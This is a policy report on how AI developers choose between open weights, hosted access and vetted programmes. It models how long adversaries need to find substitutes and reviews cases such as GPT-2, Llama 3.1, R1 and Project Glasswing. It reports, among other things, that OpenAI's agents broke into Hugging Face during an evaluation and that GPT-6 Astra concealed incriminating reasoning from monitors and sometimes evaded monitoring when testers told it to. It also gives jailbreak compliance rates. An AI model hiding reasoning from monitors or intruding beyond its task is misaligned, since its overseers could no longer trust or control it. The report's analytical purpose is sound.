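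Estimates from other groups range from about three to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that figure in October. On general ability, however, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also measured general performance and found K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. A developer worried about hacking should therefore use a lag measured on hacking, since open models may be further behind on it than on general tests.

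### Why release-date lag is only a stand-in

How much time a restriction buys depends on substitution time, which is how long a particular group needs before it can use an adequate substitute. Release-date lag is only a proxy for substitution time and can overestimate or underestimate it.

Some adversaries will gain the capability sooner than the lag suggests, because they can steal a model or buy access through a reseller before anyone publishes a comparable one. Others will take longer because they lack the chips or skill to use a model they can download.

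The lag starts with the release of the first closed model with the capability, which may not be the model under review. If a rival released a comparable closed model three months ago and the lag is four to seven months, a new restriction delays wider access by only one to four months.

A restriction can also lengthen the lag between closed and open models, because developers of open models cannot distil a closed model they cannot query. The published lags mostly compare open models with closed models that were on general sale, so a developer that gives nobody access might gain more time. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5, and an open model still matched it within five months. But other strong closed models were available during those months, so the case does not show what would have happened if every leading developer had restricted access.

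The lag may be a fair estimate of when a restriction will stop working altogether, but it does not measure how far ahead of ordinary defenders a state agency will be until then.

### Which groups a restriction delays

Commey's model deals with this by giving each group its own rate of finding a substitute. Let s be the rate for well-resourced adversaries and d the rate for defenders without special access. Under a restriction, the adversaries can expect more time with the capability than these defenders exactly when s is greater than d. Commey discounts the future, so that access next year counts for less than access today. With a discount rate of r, a group with rate x can expect the equivalent of

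x ÷ (r × (x + r))

years of access. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months, with r at 0.35. The restriction then gives adversaries 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, an advantage of about two months.

Decision-makers often care more about a particular date, such as one year from now. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−xt), where e is about 2.718. An immediate open release would add the same amount to that group's chance of having the capability by then. The table uses the four-month and seven-month lags as stand-ins for the adversary's substitution time, and it uses Commey's assumed 17 months for defenders.

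| Group | Average time to a substitute | Chance of having one within a year | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced adversary, fast | 4 months | 95% | 5 points |
| Well-resourced adversary, slower | 7 months | 82% | 18 points |
| Defender without special access | 17 months | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic misuser with no other route | None | 0% | 100 points |

On these numbers, releasing the model adds little to what a state agency will have in a year, but much to what an ordinary defender will have. It adds most to what an opportunistic misuser will have, which is the main argument for restricting the model despite the loss to defenders. The last row assumes that nobody else publishes comparable weights during the year. If someone does, both misusers and defenders will have a substitute.

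The ranking can also change if the capability is more useful to one side. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model, so release adds slightly more to adversaries than to defenders. In another, defenders find substitutes faster, and release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders.

### When release becomes better than control

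The faster an adversary can find a substitute, the less harm a restriction prevents. Commey derives the point at which releasing the weights becomes better than controlled access, for a simplified case in which harm rises in proportion to capability.

Suppose first that the adversary has no other route to the capability, so that control prevents all the harm it would do with the model. Release would allow that harm but would also help defenders and ordinary users. Against this benefit stand opportunistic misuse and the cost of being unable to recall the weights. Let k be the overall loss from release in this situation, as a fraction of the harm the adversary would do if it had the model from the first day. Release is better than control once the adversary's rate s is higher than

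r × k ÷ (1 − k)

If k is 0.5, the net benefits of release cancel half of the harm the adversary would cause. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, release is then better if the adversary would take less than 34 months on average to find a substitute. If the benefits cancel only a tenth of the harm, k is 0.9 and the threshold falls to 3.8 months.

The formula also gives the value that k must exceed for control to be better against a given adversary. That value is 0.83 if the adversary's substitution time averages seven months, and 0.90 if it averages four. So if the UK lag figures were true substitution times, control would need a strong justification on other grounds, which it may well have. If opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses outweigh all the benefits of release, k is at least 1, and control is better however fast the adversary is.

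Restricting a model takes nothing away from an adversary that already has an adequate substitute, and it may deprive defenders of a tool. The restriction is still worthwhile if it prevents enough misuse by others, or avoids a large enough risk of lasting harm, to make up for what defenders lose. But the developer should not justify it as a way to delay that adversary.

### Whether defenders can finish in time

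Many restrictions are meant to create a defender-first window, in which selected defenders have the model before everyone else. If defenders deploy protection at rate m, adversaries find substitutes at rate s and the window lasts t years, the chance that protection is in place before both the first substitute and the general release is

m ÷ (m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The first factor is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries when there is no deadline. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

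Commey's illustrative deployment rate is 2.5 a year, so defenders need 4.8 months on average. An adversary with an average substitution time of four months has a rate of 3 a year. For a half-year window, the first factor is then 2.5 ÷ 5.5, or 0.45, and the second is 0.94, so the chance of a head start is 0.43. If the average substitution time is seven months instead, the chance rises to 0.52.

| Assumptions | Adversary needs 4 months | Adversary needs 7 months |
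|---|---|---|
| Half-year window, deployment in 4.8 months on average | 43% | 52% |
| Window extended to one year | 45% | 58% |
| Window with no end | 45% | 59% |
| Half-year window, deployment twice as fast | 61% | 72% |

Doubling the length of the window helps much less than doubling the speed of deployment, because the added months are mostly ones in which the adversary probably already has a substitute. In a more extreme example from Commey, defenders take two years on average to deploy fixes and adversaries take three months to obtain a substitute. A one-year window gives defenders an 11% chance of a head start, and even an unlimited window would not raise that chance above one in nine (11.1%). Spending money on helping defenders test and install fixes may therefore improve safety more than another few months of exclusivity.

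These percentages assume constant rates, which are a poor fit for the wait until someone else trains a model. If the adversary always needed exactly four months, the chance of a head start in the half-year window would rise from 43% to 57%. If it always needed exactly seven months, the chance would rise from 52% to 71%. A developer that expects the substitute to come from an open release should therefore treat the formula's answer as pessimistic, though this applies less to a developer that fears theft, which could happen at any time.

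Other simplifications make the formula too optimistic. It models a single typical deployment and leaves out defenders who never get access, fixes that do not work, and selected defenders who leak the model.

Deployment has to mean protection running on users' machines. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws by studying patches that had not yet reached users. A fix can therefore help attackers if they see it before users install it, and a defender-first programme that counts finished patches will overestimate its head start. Some organisations are also slow to change. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a hospital, unlike a ransomware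 gang, cannot change its tactics in a week.

### How much the model depends on its inputs

Commey also compared all four release policies in a fuller version of the model, where harm grows faster than the capability gap. The comparison covered 2,048 settings of thirteen inputs, including how fast each group finds substitutes, how much opportunistic misuse there is and how much good open access does.

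Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the settings, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These are shares of the settings Commey chose to examine, not probabilities that each policy is right. When Commey narrowed the range of every input, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of settings. With wider ranges, it was best in 32.3% and safeguarded open weights in 33.4%. Someone who wanted to favour control or openness could therefore shift the results substantially by choosing the ranges.

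Opportunistic misuse and the benefits of open access affected the results more than the time adversaries took to find substitutes. Controlled access was the best option in 2.5% of settings in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Its share fell from 31.5% in the quarter where open access had the smallest benefits to 6.5% where it had the largest. By comparison, its share was 25.3% in the quarter where adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% where they were fastest. A reviewer who already has a rough figure for this lag will therefore usually learn more by investigating misuse and benefits than by making that figure more precise.

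The ranges Commey chose also include many slow adversaries. The adversary takes under seven months on average to find a substitute in only about a quarter of the settings, so the overall shares are a poor guide to what happens if the UK lag figures are roughly right.

Of the 642 wins for defender-first windows, 118 were by less than 0.01 on the model's scale, compared with a typical margin of 0.227 between the two best policies. At Commey's starting values, the best window lasted 1.72 years, but the model capped windows at two years, and Commey warns against treating the length as a recommendation.

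In separate calculations, Commey accounted for the time defenders and adversaries each need to put a downloaded model to use. Immediate release with safeguards then beat a defender-first window only when defenders needed less time than adversaries. This is directly relevant to open-weight substitutes, which reach both sides on the same day.

### Making an estimate for a particular model

Commey proposes that reviewers assess each affected group separately before anyone claims that a restriction buys time. They first specify the capability and the period, for example autonomous attacks on company networks over the next twelve months. They then list the affected groups and how each could get a substitute, and estimate each group's chance of having one by the end of the period, with and without the restriction. For defenders, they also record what protection each will deploy and by when. The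 reviewers should also state what would reopen the decision, such as new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that people have removed a model's safeguards, or defenders missing their deadlines.

Most of the numbers needed for this estimate do not exist. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured and calls on developers to start recording several of them. The table pairs each quantity with a feasible way to collect it.

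| Unmeasured quantity | How a reviewer could collect it |
|---|---|
| Time well-resourced adversaries need to get an adequate substitute by any route | For past models, record the first open-weight match and the first confirmed theft, resale or distillation |
| Time and cost for different kinds of defenders to get a substitute they can legally use | Ask a sample of hospitals, small companies and software maintainers to set one up, and time them |
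| Time from getting a model to having tested protection in place | Require selected defenders to log the dates of access, tested fix and installation |
| Number of attackers who act only because public access is easy, and the harm they do | Test how far novices get with and without the model, and compare incidents before and after open releases |
| Extra protection from wider participation, and the relative cost of attack and defence | Count fixes in software that selected defenders do not cover, and compare the cost of a working attack with that of an installed fix |
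| How often hosted safeguards block legitimate defenders, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive data can stay in-house | Give hosted and self-hosted models the same records of real attacks, and log refusals and response times |

Developers could begin by recording deployment times and refusals, because they can make record-keeping a condition of access to their models. They should record the full distribution of deployment times, since an average can hide a group of defenders that never installs the fix. The number of flaws that selected defenders have fixed so far is a separate matter, relevant to deciding whom to admit.

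It is much harder to measure how long adversaries take to find a substitute. Investigators learn only about the thefts and fraudulent accounts that someone detects, often months afterwards, so the recorded times will tend to be too long. A reviewer could use two estimates. For an adversary that has to wait for a public release, the estimate would be the open-weight lag plus a realistic set-up time. For an adversary that does not have to wait, it would be the time to the earliest confirmed case of unauthorised access to a similar model. If the restriction looks worthwhile under both estimates, the uncertainty matters less.

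Opportunistic misuse may be the hardest of the six to estimate, and in Commey's results it is also one of the most important. Comparing incidents before and after an open release cannot isolate its effect, because other models improve over the same months and attackers rarely reveal which model they used. Trials with novices avoid this problem, but they measure only what people can do with a model, so a reviewer would still have to guess how many would try to misuse it.

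## Choosing the form of release

Once a developer has some idea of whom a restriction would delay, it must choose a form of release. At the largest AI companies, this choice begins with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that a company defines in advance. When a model reaches one, the company must add safeguards.

### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

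According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as Critical in hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI plans to revise the framework, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release.

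Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cyber level when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Before the model goes to outside users, an internal governance body must accept a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, so a narrow release needs less evidence than a broad one.

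Google also allows itself to conclude that a release adds little risk if a rival's public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards. It may publish a model's weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, but it gives no formula for that judgement. Comparing a release with similar models already available is sensible for one developer on one occasion, but if every developer did it, the least careful release would set the standard for the rest. Google says its recommended security levels are of limited value to society unless the whole field adopts them.

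Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) defines its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by the kind of person a model would help. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic plans to keep filters on such models, exempt some trusted users from the filters and protect the weights from theft. A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. For these models, Anthropic recommends security at roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers.

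Anthropic says that at both thresholds, a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither its products nor theft of the weights would make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely. A developer that published the weights could hardly argue this unless its safeguards survived fine-tuning, and current safeguards do not. In practice, the developer of a model above these thresholds therefore has to host it on a server instead of releasing the weights.

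However, these are recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers do not. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original 2023 policy did commit it to act alone, by pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to match the recommendations in some situations where it can be confident that competitors are doing so too.

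Nine months later, Anthropic nonetheless stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company may therefore act more or less cautiously than its framework suggests.

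### Publishing in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version because it was worried about automated disinformation, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

OpenAI used the time to study GPT-2 with four outside research groups and to look for abuse. It reported in November that readers found text from the largest version only slightly more credible than text from the next largest. One of the research groups had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's output, which the company considered too low to rely on a detector alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

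Staging let OpenAI cancel the next release at any point, but OpenAI could not take back the versions already out. It also had little control over how long the delay would be effective. In August, two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI withheld the original for more than two months after that, but because anyone could download the copy, the delay slowed only people who did not know about it or wanted the original.

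The lack of observed misuse is hard to interpret. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or misuse may have gone unnoticed because OpenAI could not see what people did with the published versions. A developer that stages a release today would need to decide beforehand what evidence would lead it to stop before the next step, and where that evidence would come from.

### Keeping the model on a server

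GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for hacking. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached that level. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, then released it on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations received it first, with paying users and software developers to follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and then to vetted defenders.

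A model at OpenAI's highest danger level still reached the general public in under a month. Because the model met that threshold, OpenAI gave different groups of users access to different abilities, which it can do only while the weights stay on its servers.

How well this works depends on the safeguards for ordinary users. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has filters besides the model's own refusals, but a host still needs to watch accounts because repeated attempts can get through. A user who keeps trying is easier to notice than one who tries once, and OpenAI makes the model refuse more for users it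 considers high-risk.

Monitoring also has weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that some monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. This evidence concerns harmful actions by the model itself more than misuse by customers, but a host needs to detect both.

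Safeguards also burden legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes stop defensive security work, and even long tasks unrelated to security. It can later loosen or tighten the checks, or withdraw the model, but it cannot reverse an attack that has already happened or the training of a rival model on outputs it has already sold. Hosting holds back unskilled misusers for as long as the safeguards work, but better-equipped adversaries only until they find a way in or a substitute. Some failures will show up in account records and jailbreak reports, but a fraudulent account that behaves like an ordinary customer may go undetected.

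### Publishing the weights on the first day

Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model, 23 July 2024. The largest version had 405 billion weights and was competitive with the best closed models of the time. Before the release, Meta had 62 of its own staff attempt simulated hacking exercises without the model and then with it, and found no significant benefit from using it. This was useful evidence of how much the model helped those people at that time, but Meta could not withdraw the published weights if later tools made them more useful to attackers.

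DeepSeek released R1 in the same way on 20 January 2025, under a licence that permits almost any use, including training other models on its outputs. Its launch paper contained no tests for dangerous capabilities. Within a month, the American search company Perplexity had retrained R1 to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship, and published the result. Perplexity announced what it had done and why, but others could retrain R1 just as freely to help with crime and would have no reason to disclose it.

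Outside testers later found weaknesses in R1's safeguards. In September 2025, CAISI reported that an updated version complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, uses the updated R1 to argue that one company's caution has little effect on its own. Anthropic had warned that its hosted model Opus 4 potentially posed a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CFG's *Beyond the binary* notes that the open-weight R1 nevertheless scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025. CFG concedes that these benchmarks do not correspond to Anthropic's tests for weapons risk. The comparison therefore shows that the two companies applied very different standards, but not that R1 was as dangerous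 as Opus 4.

If a developer releases a model's weights on the first day, anyone with the necessary hardware can use the model immediately, and the developer keeps control only of its own service and future versions. The developer will usually learn about a failure from outsiders, either after it has caused harm or after they have found it with a test the developer could have run itself.

### Building the dangerous version first

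OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss-120b on safety grounds and tested a hostile version of the model before publishing it in August 2025. Its researchers made this version themselves because they assumed that someone would remove the model's safeguards. For biology, they trained the model to complete tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to solve security challenges by writing and running code.

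This version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High threshold in both fields. It did slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tests but did not substantially advance what was already available. Based on these comparisons, OpenAI decided it could publish the weights.

This is better evidence than a high refusal rate because it does not depend on safeguards that users can remove. Its weakness is that, as Google notes in its framework, outsiders may work much harder to draw out a model's abilities than the developer did when assessing it. They also have more time, and can use training methods and tools that did not exist on the release date. A developer should therefore want the hostile version to fall far enough below the threshold to allow for improvements over the years people will use the weights.

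A developer that passes the test still has to decide whether to include safeguards. Commey models this choice with two numbers. Let δ be the share of opportunistic misuse that the default safeguards deter, and f the share of the model's defensive value that they destroy by getting in the way of legitimate users. Well-resourced adversaries do not affect the choice, since Commey assumes that they will remove the safeguards anyway. In the simplest version of the model, the safeguards are worth including when

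δ × (harm from opportunistic misuse) > f × (value to defenders)

If removable safeguards deter 40% of misuse that would do 10 units of harm, and reduce defenders' 50 units of benefit by 5%, they prevent 4 units of harm and remove 2.5 units of benefit. They can therefore be worthwhile even though they don't stop experts.

### Hosting first and publishing later

Moonshot AI ran Kimi K3 on its own servers for eleven days in July 2026 before it published the weights. A period like this can show what people try to do with a model while the developer can still keep the weights back. Whether it is worth having depends on what the developer might learn. Suppose there is a chance p that the model has a serious danger that earlier tests missed, and a chance q that a hosted trial of t months would reveal it. Publishing a dangerous model would do harm H, and each month without the weights costs users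 a benefit b. The trial is worthwhile if

p × q × H > b × t

With p at 5%, q at 50%, H at 1,000 and b at 5, a three-month trial prevents 25 units of expected harm and costs 15. If a comparable open model is already available and publication would add only 400 units of harm, the trial prevents 10 and still costs 15, so the developer should publish at once. (The calculation ignores any harm done through the hosted version.)

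The trial is useful only if the developer would act on bad results. Moonshot had already committed to a publication date, and it kept to that date even though the British and American test of K3's safeguards had gone badly four days earlier. The eleven days worked more like a launch timetable than a safety trial. A developer that wanted a trial would have to make publication conditional on the results.

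Even after K3 is published, the 64 or more accelerators recommended for running it slow both a lone criminal and a small hospital's security team. Most people will use K3 through a company's servers, and a criminal can look for a company that does not vet its customers. If K3 enables an attack, Moonshot may see signs of it only when the attacker used Moonshot's own service.

### Two releases in biology

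Developers of biological models have tried withholding dangerous data rather than the model. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, published Evo 2 in February 2025, including its weights, code and training data. The institute trained Evo 2 on the genomes of a wide range of species to predict and generate DNA sequences. It left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, so the model performed poorly on them.

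James Black and colleagues later tested how long that protection would last once someone had the weights. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It also gained some ability to recognise variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This result is weak and far from designing a virus, but it shows that withheld data can be put back. Withholding data slows people who lack the biological knowledge or the skill to retrain a model, but without tests like this one, its failure would probably go unnoticed until an attack.

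Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. At its launch in May 2024, scientists could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work and with a daily limit. Many objected that they could not check or build on the results. In November the company published the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied for them. By then other groups had released models that performed similarly, one of them under a licence with almost no restrictions.

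Google DeepMind set these limits partly for commercial reasons, so AlphaFold 3 is only a partial example of controlling a dangerous capability. It still shows that when the underlying method is public, managed access slows people who can't train their own version. Academics waited six months for the weights, while groups able to train their own version didn't need permission. Google DeepMind could change or close the website at any time, but it has to rely on each academic who receives the weights to keep them secure.

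### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights point first to privacy and independence from providers. Hosts can try to offer privacy by promising not to look at customers' data. But a host that cannot see the data cannot monitor it for misuse, so providing more privacy weakens the main safety argument for hosting.

Commey adds that hosting can also fail irreversibly. An attacker may compromise the provider, a government may take control of it for political ends, or a single failure may affect every customer at once. Open copies avoid concentrating these risks in one provider, but a mistake in the published weights is equally permanent and reaches people no provider would have served.

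Supporters also expect wider access to improve defence. In Commey's model, the benefit comes as much from the variety of defenders as from their number, because independent maintainers look after programs, languages and countries that a central team would never reach. Opponents can answer that hosted access could reach many of the same people if it were cheap and the provider did not turn them away. Nobody has measured how often providers turn such users away.

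Evidence on the economic benefits of open-weight models is limited. CFG found few studies of them and relies on research in related fields, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national output in the long run. Open models probably have similar kinds of benefits, but that estimate does not show how large they are, or how much of them would remain if developers held back only the most dangerous models.

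Openness also lets outsiders find faults that the developer missed. Most users of ordinary software eventually install the resulting fix, but when a model is improved, careful users will install the new version and a criminal will keep the old one. Scrutiny therefore protects people from accidents better than from deliberate misuse. Accidents still matter, and CFG cites research in which well-meaning users unknowingly weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose.

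In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models makes us...*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) makes a broader case for access to both kinds of model. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means, so defenders have more to gain from a new tool. Attackers are also unlikely to rely heavily on a hosted model where a dedicated team can watch and block them. Saxe therefore wants companies to offer their best hacking capabilities widely through hosted models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

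Much of this is persuasive about well-resourced attackers, who have open-weight alternatives and good reasons to avoid being watched, but less so about unskilled attackers, who may not know how to set up an alternative or may not expect to be caught. For them, a hosted model with its hacking functions switched on could be the easiest tool to find. A company could limit that risk by requiring a quick identity check and offering the functions to everyone who passes, which would be much closer to Saxe's proposal than limiting access to a small group of selected testers.

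Saxe's main concern about open weights is that if American companies stop publishing strong models, organisations in democracies will come to depend on Chinese ones, which will run commands on their servers. Saxe accepts that stronger American open models would give attackers more capability that they could use unobserved, but considers the supply-chain risk much greater. The argument depends on American companies being unable to win these users without publishing their most dangerous models. Most organisations want help with ordinary office work and programming, and a model could be good at both while staying below the thresholds for weapons and hacking. That may become harder, because models' programming and hacking skills tend to improve together.

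Saxe also points out that the crisis predicted by supporters of restriction had not arrived by July 2026. Reports from AI companies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers using AI mostly to get better at familiar tasks, such as gathering information and deceiving people. CFG responds that, while capabilities are still rising, the absence of a catastrophe does not show that releases are safe. Both points are fair. The reports are good evidence about the models attackers had at the time, and they justify scepticism about claims that those models should never have been released, but they reveal little about a model like Astra, which OpenAI placed at the Critical level two months after Saxe wrote.

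CFG proposes publishing weights in proportion to demonstrated safety, with government testing institutes setting the thresholds and methods. This would allow most models to be released and put the burden of proof on developers of the few that might be dangerous. It would not help much if a developer in another country published a comparable model without such testing.

### A starting point

The table suggests a starting form of release. One of its questions is whether defenders could repair the harm if publishing the weights proved to be a mistake, since nobody can recall them. Harm from a software flaw that users can patch within weeks counts as repairable, while harm from a released pathogen does not. A "substitute" in the table is a comparable model whose weights are already public. If the answers are uncertain, a developer can begin with hosted access and publish the weights later, provided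 it sets a date for reviewing the decision, because the delay hurts defenders who lack access.

| Could defenders repair the harm? | Is there a substitute? | Could unskilled users do serious damage? | Form to begin with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Open weights, after testing a hostile version |
| Yes | No | No | Hosted trial, then open weights if the results meet conditions set in advance |
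| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hosted access, or open weights with default safeguards if they would be no easier to misuse than the substitute |
| Yes | No | Yes | Hosted access, with the dangerous functions limited to vetted users |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Hosted access with strict safeguards, since a better or cheaper copy could still add to the harm |
| No | No | Yes or no | Vetted users only, or no release |

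## Deciding who gets access, and withdrawing it

A developer that keeps a dangerous model on its own servers still has to decide who may use its dangerous abilities. Refusing every risky request would also stop defenders. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered legitimate security work. With trusted access, the developer checks who the user is and what work they do, then relaxes the safeguards to match.

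### How vetting works

Anthropic expanded its *Cyber Verification Program* in October 2026, and the programme's published rules cover everything from application to withdrawal of access. Users don't need to join to review code or fix known flaws, since the public models do that. People whose legitimate security work triggers the safeguards can apply from a paid account. An individual shows a physical passport, driving licence or identity card and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its administrators applies for the whole organisation.

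Applicants choose one of three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
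| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand is causing delays | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

No tier permits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data or damage in the physical world.

The higher tiers require evidence of competence. A firm that tests other companies' security can qualify for Red Team Access with one credential, such as a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Without this second route, the programme would mostly admit firms that were already well known.

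Approved accounts are worth stealing, so Anthropic also sets conditions on how organisations protect them. Defense Access requires multi-factor login and access keys that the organisation replaces at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer accept long-lived keys. The two higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic. Anthropic can enforce the rule on keys itself, but it relies on organisations to confirm that they carry out background checks.

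Approval for the higher tiers covers a named team, and the organisation cannot add other employees. An organisation needs separate permission to use the model on behalf of its customers. Anthropic accepts applications for services that deliver finished work and for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, because the vetted company would then be giving access to people nobody had checked.

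Logging lets the developer notice if a vetted user turns out to be malicious or loses control of an account. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default data retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable class of models. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic is building a system that would run the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI also has customers who let it keep no data, and it warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it might limit their access, especially if they reach its models through another company's platform.

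Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days. The published rules provide no appeal to anyone outside the company and set no deadline for Anthropic to review a withdrawal.

Appeals matter because when few applicants are malicious, most of the people rejected by even fairly accurate vetting will be legitimate users. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1% of them are malicious. The checks stop 90% of the malicious applicants but also turn away 5% of the honest ones. Ten malicious applicants get in, and of the 585 people turned away, 495 (85%) are honest.

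A developer should be able to suspend an account immediately, since an attack may take only hours. It should then give the user a reason, have someone other than the original reviewer look at the case within a fixed number of days, and keep lower-risk functions available in the meantime where it can.

### Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

In April 2026, Anthropic chose a small group of defenders to use a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. The same month, OpenAI invited individual defenders and companies to apply for access, and gave them more freedom as they passed more checks.

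Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the first of these programmes on 7 April. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before other developers had models that could find them.

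OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February. On 14 April it added tiers and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public model that refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled software without the source code.

| | Project Glasswing at launch | Trusted Access for Cyber, February to May 2026 |
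|---|---|---|
| Way in | Anthropic selected organisations | Individuals and organisations applied, though OpenAI limited the most permissive models to a smaller vetted group |
| Intended size | About 50 organisations | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
| Restricted model | Claude Mythos Preview, which had no public version | More permissive versions of public models |
| Financial help | Up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations | $10 million in usage credits |

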